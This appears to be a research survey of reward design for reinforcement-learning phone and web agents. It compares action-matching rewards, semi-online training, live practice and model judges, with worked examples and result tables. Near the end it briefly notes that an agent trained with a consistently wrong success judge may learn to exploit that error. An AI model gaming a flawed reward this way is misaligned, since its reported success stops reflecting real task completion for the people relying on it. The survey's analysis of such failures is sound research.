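An agent that operates a phone or a website receives a screenshot and responds with an action, such as tapping a point, typing text or scrolling down. Several research groups have published recordings of people doing tasks with these actions. AndroidControl, one of the larger collections, has about 14,000 runs on Android phones. In offline action matching, the model receives a recorded screen, the instruction and the actions so far.

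Matching is harder to define on a screen than in a function call, where the tool name and arguments are text. *ENVS* (2026), which covers desktop agents, points out that differently written actions can have the same effect and that similar-looking actions can lead to different states. For example, two taps at opposite ends of a button do the same thing, while two taps a few pixels apart may cancel different orders if they land on different buttons.

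### How a trainer scores a tap, a scroll or typed text

*UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with three parts. The model gets one point for choosing the recorded action type (click, scroll, back, open app or type text), one for tapping inside the rectangle around the recorded target, and one for using the required format. Because of the rectangle, a tap anywhere on the correct button counts. The reward doesn't depend on which words the agent would type or which way it would scroll.

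Training a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images, on only 136 phone examples that it had previously got wrong raised its accuracy on AndroidControl from 79.3% to 94.3% for action types and from 72.3% to 82.6% for taps. The tap test was lenient, since it accepted any tap within 14% of the screen size from the recorded point. On a harder test with high-resolution professional software, the trained model found the right element 17.8% of the time, compared with 11.8% before training and 10.8% when it was instead given supervised fine-tuning on 500 phone examples.

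The instructions in that experiment each describe a single action, such as clicking the menu icon in the top left corner, so they leave little room for a valid alternative. *GUI-R1* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included instructions that describe a whole task. It also added a point for typed text if the model's text has an F1 score above 0.5 against the recorded text. F1 measures overlap by combining the share of the model's text that appears in the recorded text with the share of the recorded text that the model reproduced.

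Luo and colleagues compared this reward with supervised fine-tuning on the same 3,000 examples. The table gives the share of steps in whole-task recordings that each model got entirely right. GUI-Odyssey contains phone tasks that span several apps.

| Model and test | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Matching reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, AndroidControl | 38.9% | 41.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, GUI-Odyssey | 26.7% | 27.3% | 41.3% |
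| 7 billion parameters, AndroidControl | 47.1% | 48.1% | 51.7% |
| 7 billion parameters, GUI-Odyssey | 34.4% | 34.4% | 38.8% |

The comparison was somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, which went through the examples once, while reinforcement learning with the matching reward went through them nine times. Luo and colleagues had also kept only examples that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which are the ones that produce updates in GRPO. Neither they nor Lu and colleagues tested whether their agents could finish a task.

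Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, later retested these models on a corrected part of AndroidControl. By their count, about 20% of the original labels had the wrong action type or coordinates. The 7-billion-parameter *GUI-R1* model got 39.7% of whole-task steps right, down from 46.5% before training, while the smaller model improved from 36.4% to 40.0%. The retest also used a stricter rule for taps, so it's unclear whether that or the corrected labels removed the larger model's gain.

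For their own training, Yang and colleagues multiply the parts of the score instead of adding them:

reward = 0.1 · format + 0.9 · (type × value × point)

Each part scores 0 or 1, and the value covers typed text, scroll directions and app names. An action with any part wrong therefore earns only the format credit. The table applies this rule to the shop example, where the customer now wants an agent to cancel order 4412 on a phone.

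| Recorded action | Model's action | Match | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Cancel" beside order 4412 | Tap another point on the same button | 1 | Yes |
| Tap "Cancel" beside order 4412 | Tap "Cancel" beside order 4421 | 0 | No |
| Tap "Cancel" beside order 4412 | Open order 4412, which has its own cancel button | 0 | Yes |
| Type "cancel order 4412" in the search box | Type "cancel order 4421" | 1 | No |

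The last row scores a match because two of the three words agree, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

### Partial verifiability

The third row of that table illustrates the main idea in *GUI-Libra*. At a given screen s, let A*(s) be the set of all actions that would correctly advance the task, and let ã(s) be the action in that set that the demonstrator took. Exact matching rewards only ã(s). Yang and colleagues call such a reward partially verifiable because a match shows that an action is valid, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is invalid, since A*(s) often contains other actions.

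An action can match the demonstration and still be wrong. The demonstrated action isn't always valid, as the labeling errors in AndroidControl show, and a lenient text comparison can accept a wrong order number. Even with perfect labels, an action that doesn't match could be either a mistake or a valid alternative.

Yang and colleagues give an example with one screen and three possible actions: the demonstrated one, a valid alternative, and an invalid one that makes the task fail.

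| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the demonstrated action | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the valid alternative | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the invalid action | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Matching score | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance of success | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The second policy has twice the matching score and fails five times as often.

Training on the matching reward can push a policy in this direction. Suppose the model has one adjustable score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Starting from policy 1, a small step along the gradient lowers the score of the valid alternative seven times as much as that of the invalid action, because the alternative is seven times as likely. Most of the probability the alternative loses goes to the demonstrated action, but a little goes to the invalid one. For a step of size 0.1, the probabilities of the demonstrated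 action, the valid alternative and the invalid action change by about +0.0046, −0.0050 and +0.0005, so the matching score rises while the chance of success falls.

With enough training on that one screen, the policy would give the demonstrated action all the probability and always succeed. The more lasting worry is that the model loses alternatives it will need elsewhere. For instance, recordings may show a person opening an app by name, which some phone environments don't allow. Yang and colleagues report that their trained model usually scrolls to find the app in those environments, so it had kept that alternative.

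### A bound on task success

To relate matching to finished tasks, Yang and colleagues prove that

J ≥ 1 − H · C · (1 − M − η)

The symbols mean the following:

- J is the probability that the agent completes a task when it acts live.
- H is the maximum number of steps.
- M is the matching score, the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrated action, averaged over recorded situations.
- η (eta) is the probability that the policy gives to valid actions other than the demonstrated one, averaged in the same way.
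- C measures how far live use departs from the recordings. For each situation and each step, divide the probability that the agent is in that situation at that step by the situation's share of the recordings. C is the largest of these ratios.

The proof starts with the recorded situations, where the average probability of a valid action is M + η, so the average probability of an invalid one is 1 − M − η. No situation is more than C times as common in live use as in the recordings, so the probability of an invalid action at any live step is at most C · (1 − M − η). A failed run contains at least one invalid action among its H steps, and the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. The probability of failure is therefore at most H · C · (1 − M − η).

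The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the demonstrated action is valid. The second is that a run fails only if the agent takes an invalid action, which isn't true when the agent runs out of permitted steps on a valid but slow route. The third is that every situation the agent reaches appears in the recordings.

With C = 1, M = 0.95 and η = 0.03, the agent takes an invalid action 2% of the time, and the bound guarantees 80% success over 10 steps and 60% over 20. If errors were independent, the success rates would be 82% and 67%. The guarantee is lower because it also covers the worst case, in which every error falls in a different episode.

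The guarantee falls to zero once H · C · (1 − M − η) reaches 1. In this example that happens at 50 steps, or at 10 steps if C is 5. The best model in *GUI-Libra* matched 64.3% of whole-task steps. If M is about that high and C is 1, a 20-step task has a guarantee above zero only if the model also gives more than 30% of its probability to valid alternatives. The recordings don't list those alternatives, so we can't use them to check whether it does.

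Even C = 1 is optimistic, because the definition compares each live step with the pool of all recorded steps. If every recorded run has ten steps and starts from the home screen, that starting situation makes up a tenth of the pool but all of the agent's first steps. C is then at least 10 even for an agent that behaves exactly like the demonstrator, and the bound for ten steps falls below zero. Comparing each live step only with the same step in the recordings would remove this factor and restore the 80%.

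The bound is therefore more useful for explanation than for calculation. A higher matching score raises the guaranteed minimum only if C and η stay roughly constant, and training can change both.

### Small mistakes and unfamiliar screens

C grows when mistakes take the agent away from the screens the demonstrators saw. Suppose an agent should delete a photo but taps the share icon beside it. This opens a menu that a competent demonstrator would rarely have opened by accident, so the recordings contain few examples of closing it. The agent is now more likely to make another mistake, which may take it to an even less familiar screen. Researchers call this compounding error, and they call the gap between recorded and live situations distribution shift.

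Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) gave a standard analysis of the problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, building on earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Ordinary statistical learning assumes that examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. The 2011 paper explains that an agent breaks this assumption because its earlier actions affect what it observes later.

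*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors accumulate in phone and computer agents. If an agent errs with probability ε at each step, the expected number of mistakes over H steps grows in proportion to Hε. Under distribution shift, however, the total loss can grow in proportion to H²ε in the worst case, because an early mistake can spoil every later step. With a 2% error rate and 20 steps, an agent that always recovers at once makes 0.4 mistakes on average, while one that gets every step wrong after its first mistake averages about 3.7 wrong steps. Over 40 steps, these averages rise to 0.8 and nearly 13.

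Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts and an expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches. The trainer adds those answers to the data and trains again, so the policy learns to perform well in the situations its own actions lead to. This requires an expert who remains available during training, so a fixed set of phone recordings isn't enough. Letting the agent practice on a working phone or in a working browser is another way to cover such situations.

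Luo and colleagues trained their model to match reference actions on recorded screens. They noticed that it never began rechecking its own reasoning, as some models do during reinforcement learning. They suggest that the model couldn't trace its wrong actions because it was trained on single images, with no environment to respond.

### Limiting drift and softening penalties

Yang and colleagues kept training offline, because live practice is slow and expensive, and tried to limit the damage in two ways.

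The first is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the one that supervised fine-tuning produced. If π₀ is the starting policy, its distance from the current policy π in a situation h is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a | h) · log( π(a | h) / π₀(a | h) )

The trainer subtracts β times this quantity from the GRPO objective, with β set to 0.001 for most models and 0.005 for one. Many recent training methods drop this penalty, and some earlier work on phone agents did too.

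Yang and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps C and η under control. If the divergence is at most ε in every situation, then

C ≤ C₀ + H · √(2ε) / ρ

η ≤ δ + √(ε / 2)

Here C₀ is the value of C for the starting model, ρ is the share of the rarest situation in the recordings, and δ is the average probability the starting model gives to actions other than the demonstrated one. An agent that stays close to the starting model can't reach very different screens or move much probability to actions that get no credit under the recordings.

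The inequalities support the direction of the argument, but the limits they give are too loose to guarantee anything. With 40,000 distinct recorded situations, ρ is at most 1/40,000, so the limit on C exceeds 56,000 even for ε = 0.01 and ten steps. The limit on η is weak because δ was probably above one half, since the 3-billion-parameter model matched only 44.5% of whole-task steps before reinforcement learning.

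The penalty is also small. In the three-action example, moving from policy 1 to policy 2 gives a divergence of 0.89, so the penalty is 0.0009 at β = 0.001, while the matching score rises by 0.2. The penalty wouldn't prevent that change on its own. Yang and colleagues observed a broader effect when they trained without the penalty. The policy's choices became much less varied, and its training reward kept rising while its scores fell on held-out recordings and in live tests.

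Their other remedy weakens the push against mismatches. Let p be the share of the group's attempts that match the recording. The trainer computes a factor

λ = min(λ₀ + κ · p, 1)

and multiplies every negative advantage by λ, leaving positive ones alone. With κ above zero, λ is smallest when few attempts match. At that point many of the others may be valid alternatives. When most attempts match, Yang and colleagues consider a mismatch more likely to be a real mistake, so it gets the full penalty.

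For the 4-billion-parameter model, λ₀ is 0.5 and κ is 1.5. If one attempt in eight matches, λ is about 0.69, and each mismatch gets an advantage of −0.26 instead of −0.38. With two matches, λ is 0.88, and with three or more, the correction no longer applies.

With the settings chosen for two of the four models, the method has almost no effect. The 3-billion-parameter model used 0.9 and 0.5, which reduces negative advantages only when exactly one attempt in eight matches, and then by less than 4%. The 7-billion-parameter model used 1.4 and −0.5, which reduces them by the same amount, but only when exactly seven of the eight match. Groups in which none or all of the attempts match produce no update unless the attempts differ in format. Any large gain in those two models must therefore have come from something else.

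The evidence for this second remedy comes mainly from the 4-billion-parameter model. Its success rate rose from 39.1% to 42.6% (four more tasks out of 115) on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of live phone tasks, and from 22.2% to 24.4% on a set of web tasks. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues report 19.1% with a constant factor of 0.75 and 20.0% with 0.9, against 25.2% with the adaptive factor. But the scores they list for the adaptive factor are identical to those given elsewhere for training with the drift penalty alone, so this comparison may show only that a constant factor did worse than no factor.

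### Does step accuracy predict finished tasks?

Step accuracy, the share of recorded steps that a model gets right, is much easier to measure than live success. To test whether it is a good substitute, Yang and colleagues saved versions of their 3- and 7-billion-parameter models during training and scored each one on AndroidControl recordings and on AndroidWorld. AndroidWorld runs tasks in emulated phones and checks the final state of the device. They allowed the agent 20 steps per task and required it to declare that it had finished.

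Across all versions, the correlation between the two scores was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. It was 0.89 for versions trained with the drift penalty and 0.63 for those trained without it. The correlation between rankings was 0.83 with the penalty and 0.53 without.

This fits the theory, but the sample is small. The reported significance levels imply about 14 versions in each group, so few that chance alone could plausibly produce the difference between 0.89 and 0.63. Versions from the same training run also resemble each other, and combining two model sizes can raise the correlation if the larger model is better at both tests.

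The relation is much weaker between different kinds of agents. The table combines results from separate parts of the paper. UGround is a second model that finds the coordinates for the main model's taps.

| Agent | Steps matched, AndroidControl | Tasks completed, AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini with UGround | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 56.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o with UGround | 57.0% | 42.6% |
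| GUI-Libra, 3 billion parameters | 57.3% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5 with UGround | 61.3% | 48.7% |
| GUI-Libra, 8 billion parameters | 64.3% | 42.6% |

Three agents with step accuracy near 57% completed 25%, 32% and 43% of the live tasks. The largest GUI-Libra model matched more recorded steps than GPT-5 but completed fewer tasks. A likely reason is that the GUI-Libra models had learned the demonstrators' habits from training data that included other AndroidControl recordings, while the general-purpose models more often chose valid actions that earned no credit because they differed from the recorded ones. The general-purpose models may also be better at recovering from mistakes, which a test on recorded screens doesn't measure.

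Step accuracy can be misleading even when comparing agents trained from the same starting model. Yang and colleagues trained a version of their 3-billion-parameter agent to act without written reasoning. On recorded web tasks, this version matched slightly more steps than the one that reasons (43.4% against 42.7%), but it completed only 12.2% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 25.2%. It also scored about seven points lower on recordings of whole phone tasks, so testing on those recordings would have provided some evidence of the problem.

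Step accuracy works best when a task has one step and one right answer. When Yang and colleagues trained models only to find a described element on a screen, scores on two separate tests rose together, with a correlation of about 0.98, and they didn't need the drift penalty. Lu and colleagues used a setting close to this one, with instructions that nearly determine the action, so their results are weak evidence about longer tasks.

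### How much of the gain came from the reward

The finished GUI-Libra models did much better in live use than their base models. Besides AndroidWorld, Yang and colleagues tested them on WebArena-Lite-v2, which has 154 tasks on local copies of websites, and Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models started from Qwen2.5-VL and the other two from its successor, Qwen3-VL.

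| Parameters | AndroidWorld | WebArena-Lite-v2 | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3.5% → 25.2% | 0.8% → 16.7% | 4.8% → 21.3% |
| 7 billion | 7.8% → 29.6% | 4.9% → 22.6% | 15.8% → 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 27.0% → 42.6% | 11.9% → 24.4% | 21.7% → 25.7% |
| 8 billion | 30.4% → 42.6% | 15.3% → 26.6% | 19.3% → 28.0% |

The Online-Mind2Web figures are averages over two language-model judges whose scores differed widely. One passed the 8-billion-parameter agent on 19.3% of tasks and the other on 36.7%, so the gains on this benchmark are more reliable than the absolute success rates.

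These gains reflect the combined effect of new data, a different kind of fine-tuning and the matching reward. Yang and colleagues took existing recordings and had GPT-4.1 write reasoning for each step, about 210 tokens on average. They then removed steps whose recorded action another model reproduced less than 30% of the time, and steps whose coordinates didn't fit the described target. That left 81,000 steps from 9,000 runs. The first filter removes many errors but may also discard valid, unusual actions, so the remaining data would be less ambiguous than the original recordings. In a separate test, filtering raised the 3-billion-parameter model's whole-task step accuracy by 4.5 points at the fine-tuning stage and by 0.5 points at the reinforcement-learning stage.

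Long reasoning makes taps less accurate, so the fine-tuning data also included a copy of each example without the reasoning. The fine-tuning gave double weight to the words of the action and four times the weight to its coordinates. Reinforcement learning used 40,000 of the steps, with fewer phone tasks, and with fewer opening steps because many runs start on similar screens.

They report a breakdown by stage for the 3-billion-parameter model:

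| Training so far | Steps matched, AndroidControl | AndroidWorld | Tasks of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 3.5% | 4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the new data | 45.7% | 5.2% | 6 |
| Copies without reasoning added | 45.5% | 11.3% | 13 |
| Extra weight on actions and coordinates | 44.5% | 13.0% | 15 |
| Matching reward, no drift penalty | 49.8% | 21.7% | 25 |
| Matching reward with drift penalty | 55.8% | 25.2% | 29 |

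Of the 25 additional tasks, 11 came from data and fine-tuning and 14 from reinforcement learning. Ten of those 14 came from the matching reward without the penalty, and the other four from the penalty. The fine-tuning changes more than doubled live success while step accuracy fell slightly, so the two measures diverged again.

The drift penalty's contribution is uncertain. It added four tasks, a small difference on a test of this size, and penalties ten and fifty times as strong gave 21.7% and 20.0%, no better than having none. But the penalty also added four tasks when the researchers left out the reweighted fine-tuning, raising success from 17.4% to 20.9%. The stages also overlap, since reinforcement learning reached that 20.9%, most of the final result, without that fine-tuning.

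The matching reward clearly helped here, and by more than one would expect given that exact matching is nearly equivalent to fine-tuning. This is probably partly because fine-tuning makes the model copy GPT-4.1's reasoning word for word, while the matching reward does not constrain the reasoning. Reinforcement learning added twelve points on AndroidWorld with written reasoning and seven without it. It also used additional computing time, and Yang and colleagues report no run that used the same amount for more fine-tuning.

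They give no such breakdown for the three larger models or for the web benchmarks, so the reward's share of those gains is unknown. They also did not train any model from the same starting point with a reward for finishing the task.

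## Phone and web agents trained by live practice

Yang and colleagues trained their agents only on recorded screens. On a working phone or browser, every action leads to a real next screen, whether or not a demonstrator would have chosen that action. If the agent opens order 4412 instead of tapping "Cancel" beside it, it reaches the order's page, where it can still cancel the order and earn the full reward. If it opens a share menu by mistake while trying to delete a photo, it gets practice at closing the menu.

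*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what old runs can leave out. Suppose an agent must log out of a website and then edit the user's profile, which it can't reach while logged out. If the runs it learned from never included logging out, it has had no chance to learn to log back in, and it may carry on as if it still had access.

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of training the same fine-tuned phone model with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training on runs collected in advance brought no improvement over the fine-tuned model, while training on real phones that carried out every action raised its success rate to 82.0%. The report explains that the next screens in collected runs are fixed, so once the policy starts to act differently, its advantages no longer reflect what its actions would do. Yang and colleagues did gain from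 training on recordings, so replay can help, but a well-prepared model may have little left to learn from it.

### What live practice costs

Each step takes time, because the device has to carry out the action and draw the next screen. A typical attempt takes 50 to 200 steps, according to Hu and colleagues. Developers make up for the delay by running many attempts at once. Wei and colleagues give each attempt its own browser, with its own cookies. The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a system that connects thousands of phones, browsers and desktop machines and has run training on hundreds to thousands of them at a time. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) cites another project that used thousands of virtual machines.

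Some actions are also irreversible. An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes cancel the wrong order, so developers need copies of apps and websites that they can reset. The simulator in *OpenMobile-2* (2026) gives each task a fixed starting state and a program that checks the result. Building such environments takes work. For *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) used AndroidWorld, the benchmark of 116 live phone tasks, but had to rewrite its connection to the emulated phones and its success checks before they could train on their company's computers.

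### UI-S1: live practice simulated on recordings

Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *UI-S1* that building environments and success checks can take more work than collecting good demonstrations. Their method, semi-online reinforcement learning, uses recordings to imitate live attempts.

The agent starts on the first recorded screen and writes its reasoning and an action. If the action matches the recording, the trainer shows the next recorded screen. The agent then reads a history of its own earlier reasoning and actions, as it would in live use, whereas ordinary offline training supplies the demonstrator's.

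If the agent's action doesn't match the recorded one, the recording has no screen to show its result. A patch then replaces the agent's action with the recorded one in the history, and the attempt continues from the next recorded screen. The trainer allows a set number of patches, one in the final version, and ends the attempt at the first mismatch after they run out. Without patches, the agent would rarely practice the later steps of a long task.

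Each step earns 0.1 for the required format, 0.4 more for the recorded type of action, and 0.5 more for a full match. The trainer then adds discounted future rewards, so that a step also gets credit for what follows. The return at step t is

Rₜ = rₜ + γ · rₜ₊₁ + γ² · rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is 0.5. The sum runs up to and including the first mismatch, so a step gets no credit for progress that came after a patch. In the example below, the agent opens the order where the demonstrator tapped "Cancel" in the list.

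| Recorded action | Agent's action | Reward | Return | Return if every step matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the shop app | Same | 1 | 1.625 | 1.875 |
| Tap "Orders" | Same | 1 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Tap "Cancel" beside order 4412 | Tap order 4412 to open it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Tap "Confirm" | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trainer computes a step-level and an episode-level advantage from these returns and uses their sum in the update. The step-level advantage compares the return at one step with the returns of other attempts at the same step. The episode-level advantage compares whole attempts and is the same for every step in an attempt.

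As printed, the formula for the episode-level score uses the return at the last step, which would contain only that step's reward. The experiments suggest that the program computes the score differently. A score based on one reward wouldn't depend on γ, but with the step-level advantage switched off, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of recorded steps the agent completed before its first mismatch from 22.3% to 26.1%. Adding the step-level advantage raised it to 27.9%, so most of the improvement came from counting future rewards.

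Lu and colleagues compared their method with fine-tuning and offline matching on the same data, starting from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL:

| Training | Steps matched, AndroidControl | Tasks completed, AndroidWorld | Tasks completed, AITW-Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 56.1% | 21.7% | 28.5% |
| Offline matching | 59.0% | 15.7% | 19.8% |
| Semi-online | 66.8% | 30.4% | 36.3% |
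| Fine-tuning, then semi-online | 68.2% | 34.0% | 40.2% |

On recorded steps, offline matching scored higher than fine-tuning, but it scored lower on both sets of live tasks, which is further evidence that step accuracy can be misleading. The semi-online method improved on all three measures without any live training.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Lu and colleagues measured the untrained model at 14.9% on AndroidWorld with their own prompt, but its published score is 22.0%, so the improvement is either 19 or 12 points. The comparison with online training is weaker because they didn't train their own agent through live practice on the same tasks. Instead, they list a published score of 30.0% for MobileGUI-7B, which did learn that way.

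Patching helped only when it did not add unfamiliar reasoning to the history. With 1,000 training examples, the agent completed 30.0% of AndroidWorld tasks without patches and 34.0% with up to one patch per attempt, containing only the recorded action. When another model supplied reasoning for the patched step, the score fell to 24.6%. When the agent wrote the reasoning itself, with the recorded action as a hint, it scored 31.4%.

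The method still can't teach the agent about alternative paths. Opening order 4412 and tapping "Cancel" beside order 4421 each earn 0.5, because each is the right type of action in the wrong place. The trainer never carries out either action, so the reward doesn't distinguish the valid alternative from the wrong cancellation. The patch also erases the agent's mistakes from its history, so the agent never practices recovering from them.

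The same limit applies to a test that Lu and colleagues propose as a less resource-intensive substitute for live evaluation. The agent works through a recording with its own history, and the test ends at the first action that doesn't match. Across the models they compared, a linear fit to these scores explains 93% of the variation in AndroidWorld success, compared with 47% for ordinary step accuracy. The test may therefore rank agents well, even though it counts every valid departure from the recording as a failure. *SOLAR-RL* (2026), a later method of this kind, also checks actions against the recording and ends each attempt at the first action that fails.

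### UI-Venus-1.5: matching first, then whole tasks

Ant Group's researchers began with reinforcement learning on recordings. Their matching reward resembled the one in *GUI-R1*, with partial credit for taps close to the recorded point. On both phones and the web, the share of steps their models got right kept rising during training, but the share of whole tasks they completed peaked and then fell. The researchers attribute this to a reward that improves single actions without guiding the model to combine them into a finished task, so they added a stage of live practice.

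In the live stage, an attempt earns a reward mainly for completing the task. With the completion reward set to 1, the formula is

R = S · d^((T − T_min) / T_min) − k · U

S is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. T is its number of steps, and T_min is the fewest steps in any successful attempt in the group. The factor d, at most 1, reduces the reward for longer attempts, and k is a penalty for each of the U outputs that the system can't read as an action.

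With d = 0.8, the two-call shortcut from the shop example would score 1, the three-call reference path 0.89 and the wrong cancellation 0. Their advantages under GRPO would be +0.82, +0.59 and −1.41. This reward would therefore encourage the shortcut, which position-by-position matching discouraged with an advantage of −1.34. It would also produce updates when every attempt succeeds, provided that the attempts differ in length.

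The table shows success on AndroidWorld at each stage, before the researchers merged the phone models with models trained for web tasks and for locating screen elements.

| Parameters | Before matching | After matching | After live practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 39.0% | 45.3% | 59.8% |
| 8 billion | 57.0% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| 30 billion | 67.1% | 68.0% | 75.5% |

Live practice added between 7.5 and 14.5 points, more than matching reference actions did at every model size. The largest model gained less than a point, or about one task, from matching and then 7.5 points from live practice.

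The live stage also added new tasks and computing time, so the change of reward may not explain the whole gain. More matching probably would not have produced it, though, since whole-task success had already begun to fall. The researchers don't report a model that skipped matching and went straight to live practice, so the value of matching as preparation is unmeasured.

### WebAgent-R1: a single reward for the finished task

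Wei and colleagues show how well web agents can learn from a plain outcome reward, and what they need before that learning can start. Their agents read the text of web pages and work on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on local copies of sites including a forum, a shop and a map. Rules check the final state for signs of success, such as a particular page or confirmation message.

The models were first fine-tuned on 9,460 demonstrations and then trained live on 647 tasks. On 165 other tasks, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 6.1% to 20.0% after fine-tuning and to 33.9% after live training. The success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 8.5% to 20.6% and then to 44.8%, higher than the 39.4% that OpenAI's o3 scored without special training.

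Without the demonstrations, live training made the Qwen model slightly worse. The model often left out required parts of a command and so rarely earned a reward. Overcoming sparse rewards therefore depended heavily on imitation, even though the reward itself used no reference trajectory.

More imitation didn't always help. Fine-tuning on demonstrations with long written reasoning gave the Qwen model a higher starting score, 24.5%, but live training raised it only to 30.3%. Wei and colleagues suspect that the model had learned fixed patterns of reasoning and explored less. Some scores also fell during live training, which the averages don't show. The ordinary Qwen model dropped from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum tasks, though it improved greatly on the code-sharing site.

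They didn't compare this reward with a denser one. The nearest comparison is with WebRL, an earlier method that uses a trained model to judge whether an attempt succeeded. WebRL brought the same Llama model to 42.4%, four fewer tasks out of 165 than their method. But WebRL also gives a reward only for completing the whole task, and it differs in other ways, so the result is weak evidence about whether rewards along the way would help.

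### Denser rewards during live practice

There is a reason to expect that they would. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) classifies failures on the full WebArena benchmark and finds that agents getting stuck in unproductive loops account for 42–49% of them. Its method rewards progress towards intermediate goals, using the change in a score Φ from one state to the next:

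Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

These changes add up to the final score minus the initial one, so an agent that goes forward and then back to where it started earns nothing overall from the loop.

Someone still has to choose the intermediate goals, and this can reintroduce the problem with reference trajectories. *StainFlow* (2026) points out that a fixed list of milestones can miss real progress when an agent takes a shortcut, enters an app another way or does things in a different order.

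Chen and colleagues trained a model to judge whether each action helps or hurts progress towards the goal, so a valid action can count as correct even if it departs from a fixed path. They trained it on 52,000 screens with proposed actions, which people had labelled as helpful or harmful. They then used the model's judgments, with a small format reward, to train a phone agent live. The agent's success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 32.8% to 40.5%, compared with 37.0% when the same algorithm used an outcome reward.

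This is the most direct comparison here of dense and sparse rewards in live training, and the dense reward led to about four more successes out of 116 tasks. However, the judge had an advantage because half of its training examples came from AndroidWorld itself. Some of the gain may come from those 26,000 human labels rather than the more frequent reward. Good labels were also hard to get automatically. In a check of 100 examples, people labeled 98% correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-4o with a basic prompt and 92% with an improved one.

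Judging every step adds to the cost of live practice. For this reason, *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026), which trains agents on virtual iPhones, uses a relatively light model, Gemini-3.5-Flash, as the judge. The paper's method combines step rewards with a reward for the whole task, and penalizes an agent that keeps acting after the task is done.

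### When a model decides whether the task is done

A program can check whether a phone setting has changed or a file exists. For tasks without such a check, developers often use a model to judge success from screenshots. UI-Venus-1.5 uses both methods, and its judge model receives the task and the final screenshot.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, studied how the judge's instructions affect its verdicts. In one example, the user asks the agent to add text at the top of a note, but the agent puts it below the existing text. Judges that look only for the requested text pass the attempt. Their method, AdaptRubric, sorts the task into one of eight categories, such as creating, deleting or sending something, and retrieves a checklist for that category. A model then adds up to two checks based on the exact request, and the judge applies the whole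 list to at most ten screenshots.

The experiment compared AdaptRubric with three earlier judges (DigiRL, ZeroGUI and OS-Themis) in live training on MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Every run started from the same 8-billion-parameter agent, and only the judge changed. The table also gives each judge's accuracy and cost on a separate set of 1,409 recorded attempts, with the same 8-billion-parameter model doing the judging.

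| Judge | Correct verdicts | Model calls per attempt | Tokens per attempt | MobileWorld after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Themis | 78.7% | 15.25 | 173,000 | 22.22% |
| ZeroGUI | 83.3% | 3.98 | 71,100 | 22.22% |
| DigiRL | 78.7% | 1.00 | 16,600 | 23.08% |
| AdaptRubric | 84.0% | 3.00 | 19,100 | 23.93% |

Training with any of the four judges raised the agent's score above its starting 19.70%, a figure that Xiong and colleagues took from another paper. The differences between judges are too small to rank them. With about 117 tasks, each task is worth 0.85 percentage points. AdaptRubric led the weakest results by two tasks, and the reported uncertainty in its score is one task either way. DigiRL's judge tied for the least accurate, but the agent trained with it scored second-best. AdaptRubric may also have had an advantage because its checklists came partly from attempts at MobileWorld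 tasks.

The most accurate judge, AdaptRubric with the 8-billion-parameter model, still makes errors that matter when success is rare. On the recorded attempts, about half of which had succeeded, it recognized 86% of the successes and wrongly marked about 18% of the failures as successes. If its error rates were the same for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, about 45% of the attempts it rewarded would be failures.

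Training can still work because a successful attempt remains much more likely than a failed one to earn the reward. Random judging errors mostly add noise, but consistent errors are worse. If a judge always accepts text in the wrong part of a note, the reward doesn't train the agent to put it in the right place, and the agent may learn to exploit the error.

Showing the judge more of an attempt makes it less likely to miss a success. When Xiong and colleagues gave ZeroGUI's judge the last ten screenshots instead of the last two, its average accuracy across eight models rose from 79.1% to 85.0%. It recognized 84.9% of successes instead of 70.7%, while the share of attempts it passed that had really succeeded stayed at about 85%. *GSAR* (2026) instead uses successful attempts to identify the screen elements that should be present at the end. This allows different routes to the same result,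 but it needs some successes to learn from.

MobileWorld also has programmed success checks, which Xiong and colleagues used to label attempts when they built their checklists. They don't report a training run that used those checks as the reward, so their experiment doesn't measure how much performance an agent loses when the reward comes from a judge instead of a program.

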